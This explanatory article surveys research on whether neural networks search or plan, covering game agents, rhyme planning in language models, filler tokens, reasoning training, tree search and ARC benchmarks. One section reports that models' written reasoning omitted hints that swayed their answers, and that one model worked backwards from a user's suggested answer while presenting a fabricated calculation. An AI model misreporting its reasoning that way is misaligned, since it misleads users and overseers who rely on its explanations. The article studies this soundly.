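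Unfamiliar situations are a better test, because rules tied to particular squares should fail on a larger board. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the Sokoban agent's output stage, which only worked for one board size, and tested the rest of the network on varied levels without retraining it. It solved 221 of 486 levels within the original size and 64 of 484 that were larger in both directions. On simple but long zigzag levels, it succeeded up to 15×15 but failed at 16×16 and above, however much extra time it had. The procedure carries over to new boards, but much less reliably than a written search program would. For chess, Cruz suggests testing slightly altered rules, which would help to distinguish look-ahead from memorised patterns.

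### One good line or several options?

A network that follows one promising line into the future is looking ahead but not searching. In their 2024 Sokoban study, Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. A network that searches in this sense also reasons explicitly. The researchers looked for a comparison of plans in the agent but found none. They could not read a separate value for each plan, and the number of extra steps a level needed was unrelated to the work that A*, a standard search program, did on it. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent did not search.

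The later study of the same network suggests the opposite. In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going right and then down or down and then right. The network's activations initially represented both routes. At each square, the channels for different directions suppress one another, so the slightly stronger route grew stronger while the other weakened and disappeared within about two steps. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active. They compare these activations to a value function because targets strengthen a route and obstacles weaken it. They conclude that the agent is a learned optimiser.

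The agent loses points for every step, yet how strongly the network represents a route does not reflect the route's length. Short routes tend to win because they connect the box to the target sooner. This method can go wrong, and the researchers used their knowledge of it to make the agent take the longer of two paths. Still, the network represents alternative routes, predicts where pushes take the box, and chooses between routes through a competition that depends on those predictions. That amounts to a limited form of search, because the competition is between directions at a square, not between fully evaluated plans.

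This result may depend partly on the agent's design, which has a place for every square and repeats its calculations. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a Sokoban network without loops and in an agent playing a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

For Leela's network, the evidence of comparison is weaker. Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line and did not test for alternatives. Cruz tested for them using 609 puzzles with two good first moves, where the network gave each move a probability of around 50%. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made the network favour the first move of the other line. This is partly arithmetic, because probabilities add up to 1 and lowering one must raise others. But the disrupted move was two moves ahead, so the network's support for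 each first move seems to depend on the moves that follow it. The network then picks the move with the most support. That would be a comparison of predicted outcomes if the support reflects where the lines lead and not just how familiar they look.

The forgotten puzzles show how unreliable any such comparison is. Besides choosing moves, Leela's network estimates who will win. Sandmann and colleagues ran it on the positions after the correct move and after the wrong move it had preferred. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move the better chance of winning. An outside program that compared the two estimates would have found the correct move in nearly all of these puzzles, even though the network chose the wrong one in a single pass.

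## Do language models weigh alternatives before they write?

A language model ranks every possible next token in each forward pass, but the ranking may reflect only which words usually go together. To reason explicitly within a pass, it would also have to predict where different continuations lead and compare them. Researchers look for this with tasks in which a later word constrains the words before it, the best-known being rhyming verse.

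### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have produced this rhyme by improvising until the last word and only then looking for one that fits, or by choosing the last word first and writing towards it. The researchers expected the model to improvise.

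Researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward blocks using 30 million features, units that are mostly inactive and often respond to one recognisable concept. They then traced which features had contributed to the word "rabbit" at the end of the second line. Important ones were active at the line break, before the model had written any of that line. The end of "grab it" in the first line activated features for that rhyme, which activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". Each candidate's features then raised the probability of that word at the end of the second line.

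To check this, the researchers changed the features in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit", and the earlier words changed to suit it: "His hunger was a powerful habit". The "rabbit" features had also helped to produce "like" in the original line, by activating features for comparisons. In another test, they suppressed both candidates and inserted a feature for "green" from a different poem, which affected the last word only when they did it at the line break. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases.

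The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tools missed these features in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan. They also say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, so the published cases are the successful ones.

### Two candidates without a visible comparison

Lindsey and colleagues describe the model as considering multiple possibilities in advance. Two active candidates fit that description, but they also fit a simpler account, in which associations determine the word and the model then writes a line that leads to it. Suppose the rhyme adds 2 points to both "rabbit" and "habit", and the word "carrot" adds another 3 to "rabbit". "Rabbit" then beats "habit" by 5 to 2 without the model having predicted what either line would be like.

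The choice of rhyme would be explicit reasoning only if it depended on the lines that the candidates make possible. In the Sokoban agent, an obstacle further along a route weakened that route. The rhyme experiment includes no comparable result, such as a candidate losing strength because no sensible line leads to it. The researchers changed the candidates directly, which shows what follows from a choice but not how the model makes it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can work towards a goal within its activations, but weak evidence that it compares outcomes.

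### Preparation or by-product?

A model's activations can contain information about later words even if the model hasn't prepared for them. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes "breadcrumbs" from "pre-caching". A breadcrumb is information that helps to predict the next word and happens to be useful for later ones, such as a representation of food after the word "carrot". Pre-caching means computing something because it will help with later words, even though it doesn't help with the next one.

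Normal training can produce pre-caching because later positions in a text use activations from earlier ones. When the network makes an error in predicting the fiftieth word, training also adjusts how it processes the tenth. Wu and colleagues blocked this effect, so that training improved each position's calculations only for that position's own prediction. If a model trained this way does much worse than a normal one, the normal model must have been pre-caching.

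In one artificial task, a two-layer transformer had to add up a function of ten earlier numbers. The practical method was to compute the function for each number as it arrived, before the result was needed. The normally trained model had an error of 0.007, while the model trained without the signal from later predictions had an error of 1.26, no better than always answering zero. On ordinary text, the difference was small for models the size of GPT-2, which suggests breadcrumbs, meaning that computation useful for the current prediction also helps with later ones. The difference was no longer negligible for a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

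How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on an artificial grammar held information mainly about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths held a good deal of information about much later steps.

### Rhymes and articles in open models

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard for planning. A representation of a later word must both cause the model to write that word and shape the words before it to fit. They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on openings such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows.

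The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Features for "accountant" were active before the article, and switching them off made "an" less likely. Boosting such features made "an" much more likely in cases where the models had failed, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In a similar test, the smaller models could work out how many dogs were left but didn't use the number early enough to avoid phrases like "there are 1 dog".

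Couplets require planning over a longer distance, and even the largest model seldom planned them. It rhymed about 60% of the time, usually by attending back to the first line near the end of the second and retrieving the rhyming sound. When the researchers changed the stored sound, the larger models often produced the new rhyme, but the words leading up to it fit the new rhyme no better than the original words did.

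Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reached a more positive conclusion, that planning is universal from 1 billion parameters upwards. They calculated the average difference between a model's activations on lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added it to the activations at the end of a first line. This changed the ending of a line by Gemma 2 9B from "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light". They also took second lines that the models had written normally, hid the first line and the last word, and asked the models for the missing word. The models chose the right rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line led towards it to some extent.

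However, their intervention often worked best on the last word of the first line. Changing the activations there may change the model's record of which sound to match, and that would change the rhyme whether the model plans it or chooses it at the last moment. To separate these cases, Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, replaced only the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this changed the rhyme in up to 63% of samples. It had almost no effect in any other model they tested, including Llama-3 with 70 billion parameters, although probes could detect information about the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest models. Greater size therefore isn't enough to produce this kind of planning.

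In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) found no plan at the line break in four models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. In the patching test, the rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines with patching and in 4 without it. Jacopin thinks this limits where Anthropic's result applies but doesn't refute it, because these models are far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Combining facts in one pass

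To predict where an option leads, and then what follows from that, a model must use one intermediate result to get the next. Questions that combine facts test this ability, though they don't involve choosing between options. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Texas were active while the model produced this answer, and when they replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model also used a shortcut that led to "Austin" without first identifying Texas.

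Answers to such questions are hard to interpret because Dallas and Austin may appear together many times in a model's training data, so the model may be using that association as a shortcut. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoids this problem by training models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models could combine an invented fact with a real one, but not two invented facts.

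*Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a controlled test of models trained from scratch. When a prompt required one step to reach a person's year of birth, every model was right at least 99% of the time. When the models had to go through a second person, most scored close to chance. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and most of their advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. Larger models might do better, but three steps would presumably require even larger training runs.

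Commercial models get further. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asked them, for example, to name the flower of the US state whose position in the order of joining the union equals Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod. GPT-4 answered 3.9% of such three-step questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, answered 18%, and *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) notes that this rose to 34% when the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 300. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions. Gemini's figures are less certain because its reasoning can't be switched off, and Greenblatt's workaround may have let some hidden reasoning through.

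### Mathematics without written steps

Greenblatt measured mathematical ability in the same way in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve* (2025). The models had to give a number immediately, with no working. One set of problems was arithmetic with five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99. The table shows the share of correct answers when the problem appeared once in the prompt and when it appeared ten times.

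| Model | Year | Problem once | Problem ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 10.5% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 43.2% | 60.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 44.0% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2025 | 15.7% | 13.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 53.2% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 25.0% | 33.3% |

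The best score rose from 6.7% to 53.2% in about three years, but the increase was uneven. GPT-5.1 scored barely higher than GPT-4o. The companies don't publish the sizes of these models, so the table doesn't show how much of the increase came from scale and how much from better data or training. The table ends in December 2025, so it doesn't include the models of 2026.

Greenblatt's other set contained 907 fairly easy competition problems. Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% of them immediately and 51.2% when the prompt contained the problem five times. Meaningless filler helped about as much. Accuracy was 51.0% when the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 before the answer, and about the same with rows of dots or placeholder Latin. Accuracy hardly changed when Greenblatt removed the sentence explaining the filler, so that sentence didn't cause the gain.

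Filler probably helps because a longer input adds parallel computation, though it doesn't allow a longer series of dependent steps. Greenblatt also cautions that the gain may be limited to arithmetic, which most of the competition problems involve.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that filler did not help two older models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, on common tests, although transformers trained to use filler could match written reasoning on certain artificial tasks. Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, was the first model in which Greenblatt could measure an improvement, and nobody had trained it to use filler. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that filler helped a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters on a counting task but not in arithmetic. In multiplication, filler made of Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5%, while lists of animals or fruits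 reduced it to almost zero.

### Slow growth within a pass

Written steps make a much larger difference than filler or a newer model. On the competition problems, Opus 4 solved 37.0% without written steps, and Opus 4.5, released six months later, solved 45.2%. When Greenblatt let Opus 4.5 reason in text first, it solved 90.6%, a gain of about 45 percentage points, compared with 8 from the newer model. Repeating the problem also had a modest effect when measured by how long the problems would take a person. Greenblatt estimates that it lets a model solve problems that would take about 1.3 times as long.

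Models can now do more computation in a single pass. When each problem was repeated, Opus 4.5 solved about half of those that it estimated would take a strong secondary-school student three to four minutes. One asked how many ways there are to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The first tentacle has seven possible partners, the next free one has five and the next has three, which gives 7 × 5 × 3 = 105. This calculation counts alternatives but doesn't require choosing between them, so better scores on such problems don't show that the model predicts and compares the results of different choices.

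Planning towards a later word has grown more slowly, and Hanna and Ameisen suggest why. A model must learn both to represent the later word and to adapt the words before it, which takes a different mechanism for articles than for couplets. Simpler improvements reduce the training error sooner. Training on existing text also hides the consequences of failing to plan. If the model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the text still supplies "an", and the model continues from the correct word. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own writing has to continue from its mistakes, so Hanna and Ameisen expect such training to put more pressure on it to plan. Changing the training method in this way could make planning more useful without enlarging the network.

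## Is the reasoning that language models write out a real search?

When Claude Opus 4.5 could reason in text before answering, it solved twice as many of Greenblatt's competition problems as when it had to answer immediately. This doesn't show whether the text contains a search. A chain of thought might set out several approaches, work out where each leads and keep the best one, or it might follow a single series of steps from start to finish, as people do in long multiplication.

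### How text turns a network into a loop

Each token a model writes becomes part of the input to its next pass, so writing lets a network of fixed depth run in a loop. A network with 96 layers can perform at most 96 layers of computation in series in one pass, but up to 96,000 over 1,000 written tokens.

Later passes through a language model can use activations from earlier ones, but only the chosen token carries a finished result from the last layer back to the first. A choice among 128,000 tokens conveys at most 17 bits, so a model has to write out a long intermediate result to build on it.

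*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) uses a number puzzle called Countdown, in which a model can write out a search. Suppose the task is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, using each number once. A model might write 25 + 3 + 4 = 32, note that 30 is left over, drop the attempt, and find (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32. The text then contains two options, the result of each, and a comparison with the goal. This is explicit reasoning if those lines determine the model's answer.

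### Training on answers that a program can check

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, documents how such text can develop. The company's researchers started with a 671-billion-parameter base model that had only learned to predict text. They gave it questions in mathematics, coding and logic and prompted it to reason before answering, but provided no examples of good reasoning. They called the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

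For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions. A program compared the final answers with the known answer, or ran the code on test cases, and a further reward depended on using the required format. Leaving the format aside, each solution gets a reward *r* of 1 or 0, and training uses this quantity:

advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct solutions more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable. AlphaZero's search supplied a target for every move, but here one score covers thousands of tokens, so training also reinforces useless detours in correct solutions.

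Training ran for 10,400 steps with 32 questions each and produced about 5.3 million solutions. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The solutions also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not favour length.

The content changed as well. DeepSeek's researchers counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. The word "wait" was almost absent early on and rose sharply after step 8,000. In one solution, the model squared both sides of an equation twice, then stopped and started again from the first line.

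Part of this rise may simply reflect longer solutions, since longer texts contain more of most words. At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum length of a solution to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. The higher limit may therefore explain part of the late surge in "wait".

### What the base model could already do

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes sometimes. DeepSeek's base model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and on some web pages containing answers generated by OpenAI's models. To rule out the influence of those answers, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model released before the first reasoning model. It reached 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for a conventionally trained version. The improvement therefore didn't require text from reasoning models, but people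 also check and correct themselves in writing, and base models learn from that.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested how much reinforcement learning adds by giving base models and their trained versions many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as *k* grew. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

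A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems on a single attempt. With 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both, since its chance of solving each one is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ = 99.4%. Now suppose training raises the chance to 60% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 2% to 30%, but the trained model can solve only one of the two problems, however many attempts it gets.

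Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest school-level problems that the base model had solved, and found valid reasoning for 24 out of 25. They also saw the same pattern in coding, where guessing rarely passes the tests.

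The claim that a solution was "already in" the base model is meaningful only for a given number of attempts, because the model gives every text some probability. If it gives each token of a 1,000-token proof a probability of 0.9, it will write that exact proof about once in 10⁴⁶ attempts. Yue and colleagues' finding is significant because they needed at most a few thousand attempts. But their models had no more than 32 billion parameters, and they left open whether much longer training would change the result.

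If a base model succeeds once in 256 attempts, something also has to identify the successful attempt. In these tests, a program with access to the correct answer selected it. A trained model that is right on most first attempts doesn't need that help, so training made a difference even where it added no new solutions.

### When training adds something new

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) argues that results conflict because studies used problems of different difficulty. The researchers trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Further training with reinforcement learning on problems of the same length improved accuracy on single attempts but not pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts.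 When they instead used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, pass@128 rose on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations. This shows that the models learned to carry out longer calculations, but not that they learned to compare options.

A model learns nothing from a problem if all 16 of its attempts fail, because every reward then equals the average and every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) got round this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning, they gave the model 20 problems near its limit, with worked solutions. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. However, the new solutions came partly from a teacher, which fits Yue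 and colleagues' finding that a model can gain new reasoning patterns by imitating a stronger one.

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models to combine skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues report in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that models can acquire new skills by combining ones they have. In *Select and Improve* (2026), training on chains of three to five problems helped only if the model had first seen chains of two. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on two separate skills but usually failed when a problem needed both. They also stayed near zero on most problems that called for a new strategy. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a theoretical result that, in many cases, reinforcement learning succeeds only if the base model already covers the desired answers well.

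### Why one model improved and another did not

Gandhi and colleagues trained two base models of about the same size on Countdown in the same way. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Even before training, Qwen more often wrote text that checked a result, abandoned a failed approach, set a subgoal, or worked backwards from the target. Llama seldom wrote any of these.

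To test whether this caused the difference, the researchers first trained Llama on examples containing such habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen. Examples with the right habits but wrong answers worked equally well. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder tokens left Llama at 30 to 35%, so extra tokens alone did not help.

These experiments suggest that the models learned the habits of written search in earlier training, and that reinforcement learning made those habits more frequent when they led to correct answers. In models that had learned all four habits, checking their work and abandoning failed approaches became more common, while the other two faded. Late in training, Qwen often stopped commenting on its failures and wrote one attempt after another until one worked. Such a text is still a search, although it would contain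 few words like "wait".

### Tree search over sentences

If written reasoning is a search, a tree search algorithm might do it better. DeepSeek tried this before settling on its simpler method. It split answers into steps, used Monte Carlo tree search with a value model to find solutions, and trained on the results, hoping the model would keep improving as AlphaZero had.

Two problems stopped them. Text branches far more than chess does, and when they limited the number of branches, the search could get stuck on mediocre solutions. They also couldn't train a value model that judged unfinished solutions well enough to keep improving. They found that search with an existing value model can still improve answers, and they caution that their failure doesn't prove the approach can't work.

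Eric Jang gave a similar account in 2026 on the Dwarkesh Podcast. AlphaZero's selection rule depends on how often the search has tried each move. A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so 800 play-outs visit the good ones many times. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 20 tokens, and a model will hardly ever write the same one twice. Almost every visit count then stays at 0 or 1, so the counts can't help the rule choose between sequences. Jang added that the rule might favour thoughts that are obviously correct but don't help solve the problem. But Jang also said "the jury is still out", and thought that forward search might return in another form, perhaps in mathematics, where one can often back up and see which paths look good.

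Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, avoid the problem of unique sentences by having the model write a limited number of candidates at each point and searching only among those. Using Llama2-7B, a language model from 2023, they tested AlphaZero's rule for dividing the play-outs and an alternative called sequential halving, which removes the weaker half of the candidates after each round. With eight candidates and 24 play-outs, each candidate first gets one play-out, then the best four get two more each, and then the best two get four more each.

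| Search budget | School maths, AlphaZero's rule | School maths, halving | Game of 24, AlphaZero's rule | Game of 24, halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.0% | 55.1% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Medium | 56.7% | 57.9% | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Large | 53.6% | 58.4% | 82.9% | 85.3% |

With AlphaZero's rule, a large budget made the results worse, because the search spent most of its play-outs on a few candidates and neglected better ones. Halving removed this problem. For comparison, the researchers had the model write 32 complete solutions and used the value network to pick one. This method scored 53.4% on the school problems and 54.1% on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Tree search helped a lot on the Game of 24, which has many dead ends, but only a little on the school problems. These results come from an old model with no reasoning training, so they don't show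 what tree search would add to a current one.

One advantage of written search over separate attempts is that later attempts can use what earlier ones revealed. DeepSeek compared R1, a more polished successor to R1-Zero, with GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training. On the 2024 AIME, a majority vote over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8% with one chain per problem. The models differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing out the search.

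R1 also writes more for harder problems, from under 7,000 tokens for easier competition problems to over 18,000 for the hardest. But its search is unsystematic. No program keeps a list of untried options, and a chain of reasoning can stay on a wrong path to the end. R1 solved 90.0% of the AIME problems at least once in 64 attempts, so single chains often missed solutions that the model could find.

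### Planning tests and long puzzles

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati has long argued that language models can't plan. His group tested them on problems about rearranging stacks of blocks. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* recounts that larger models did better on the original problems, but scores fell to almost nothing when the researchers renamed the objects and actions. New names should not affect a planner that works from the rules, so the drop suggested that the models relied on familiar wording.

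The same essay objects that the disguise was unfair because a model might fail by misreading the problem. Some versions used phrases that go against normal English, such as one object "feasting" another, and others used random strings of letters that people would find nearly incomprehensible.

Reasoning models then did much better. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. It solved only about 24% of longer problems, which needed at least 20 moves, while a conventional planning program solves them all. Training in written reasoning thus removed much of the weakness, but o1-preview was still far less reliable than a program built to search.

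Apple researchers made a similar case in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested reasoning models on increasingly hard puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that point the models also began to write less, although they had room for more.

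Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), criticized the experiment's design. The shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 disks, and the models had to list every move, which could exceed their output limit. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the moves, models wrote correct ones. Some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, but the researchers marked the models wrong for not solving them.

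The output limit can't explain every failure, because models already struggled at around ten disks, which require 1,023 moves and fit easily within the limit. A small error rate might explain these failures, since a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete 1,023 moves without a mistake only 36% of the time. The researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken had explained earlier failures the same way. With a 5% chance of error at each step, a 15-step task succeeds less than half the time.

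The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of search. A simple known rule gives the next move at every point, so a player who follows it never has to compare options. Failure on a large tower shows that a model can't carry out a long procedure reliably. The block problems and river crossings are better tests, because a player may have to try a move and take it back.

### Text that leaves out what drove the answer

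Even a chain of reasoning that reads like a search may not be what produced the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested this by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted option, which showed that the hint had influenced it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

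Lindsey and colleagues traced a case of this kind inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had to multiply 5 by the cosine of a large number and round down, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. The model couldn't compute the cosine. It worked backwards from the suggestion, wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, and presented 5 × 0.8 = 4 as an ordinary calculation.

These results show that the text can be incomplete or misleading, but not that it is useless. Someone can use a clue to answer a multiple-choice question without writing any steps, but when a task needs more steps in series than one pass through the model allows, the text has to carry the intermediate results. When He and colleagues erased the written reasoning of models that tracked long shuffles, accuracy fell to chance. To show that a written comparison decided an answer, researchers would have to change the comparison, for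 example by altering the predicted result of one option, and see whether the model chose differently.

### Open problems solved in 2026

In 2024, François Chollet held that language models only match patterns from their training data and would never do the work of AI researchers, however large they became. Results from 2026 contradict this. In October, an internal Claude model found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT without human input, as Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. The algorithm refutes the exponential time hypothesis, which states that any method of solving 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with *n*. Many other results in computer science assumed this hypothesis. OpenAI's AI also refuted it, with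 a computer-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of AI, followed in November.

No model could have retrieved these answers whole, because nobody had written them down. The successes are also strong evidence against the view that training only helps models repeat familiar solutions, although the models may have combined familiar steps in a new order. They are weaker evidence of search, because a finished proof leaves out the abandoned steps. It doesn't show whether a model compared approaches in its text, compared them in its activations, or produced many attempts from which a checking program picked the one that succeeded.

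## How well do current systems learn unfamiliar games and puzzles?

ARC Prize's benchmarks consist of puzzles and games that people designed for testing and mostly keep secret, so a system can't simply have stored the answers. The newest benchmark also counts how many moves a system needs to learn each game. The record of a game contains every move, unlike a finished proof, which leaves out the abandoned steps.

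### Rules from a few coloured grids

François Chollet introduced the first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured input and output grids and must produce the output for a new input. The grids have at most 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the puzzles require only very basic knowledge, such as simple geometry and the idea of an object.

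In an invented puzzle of this kind, the first example shows a red square moving from the top left corner of a 3×3 grid to the bottom left corner. At least three rules fit: flip the grid top to bottom, move the square down two cells, or let it fall to the bottom. In the second example, the square moves from the centre to the cell directly below. Flipping the grid would leave it in the centre, and moving it down two cells would push it off the grid, so of these three rules only falling fits both examples.

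The test grid has a blue square in the top right corner and a red one directly below it. The red square falls to the bottom, and the blue one lands on top of it. Neither example had two squares in one column, so the solver also has to know that solid objects don't pass through one another.

ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but requires more steps and combinations of rules. Its puzzles take people about 300 seconds each on average, compared with about 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

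### Puzzle scores from 2020 to 2026

For years, making language models larger barely raised their scores on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), put GPT-3 at 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o at 5% in 2024. Search programs did better. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of 43.0% for a June 2024 system by Ryan Greenblatt, which had a language model write and refine thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle.

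In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. Chollet said o3 could adapt to new tasks, an ability "never seen before in the GPT-family models". o3 had trained on the benchmark's public training puzzles, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that both scores came from 100 private puzzles used to check for overfitting.

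Methods other than written reasoning also worked. An entry in the 2024 competition scored 53.5% on the private puzzles using test-time training, which keeps adjusting a network's weights on the examples from the puzzles it has to solve. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that learned this way from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It solved 44% of the public test puzzles without a built-in procedure for listing and comparing rules. But Vakde points out that every concept in those puzzles also appears in the training puzzles, and the same method solved only 7% of ARC-AGI-2.

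Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents a system with no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, and it solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public test puzzles. Neural networks and program search can therefore each learn some new rules from a few examples without the other, though neither got far on the harder benchmark.

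*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Commercial models improved faster. ARC Prize scored Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% in December 2025, and its *Results* show GPT-5.6 at 92.5% the following July.

ARC Prize suspects that some of this progress came from training on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The evidence is circumstantial. Language models receive the puzzles as grids of integers, and while solving one, Google's Gemini 3 wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. ARC-AGI uses those colours, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. The model was evidently familiar with the format, but this doesn't show that it had seen the private solutions.

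### Games without instructions

A grid puzzle tests whether a system can find a rule that gives the answer when applied. As the sliding puzzle showed, a player who knows the rules of a game may still have to find a winning sequence of moves. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests both abilities. It has 135 games, 25 of them public. The player sees a 64×64 grid in up to 16 colours and can use some combination of five keys, an undo button and clicks on the grid, but isn't told what the controls do or how to win.

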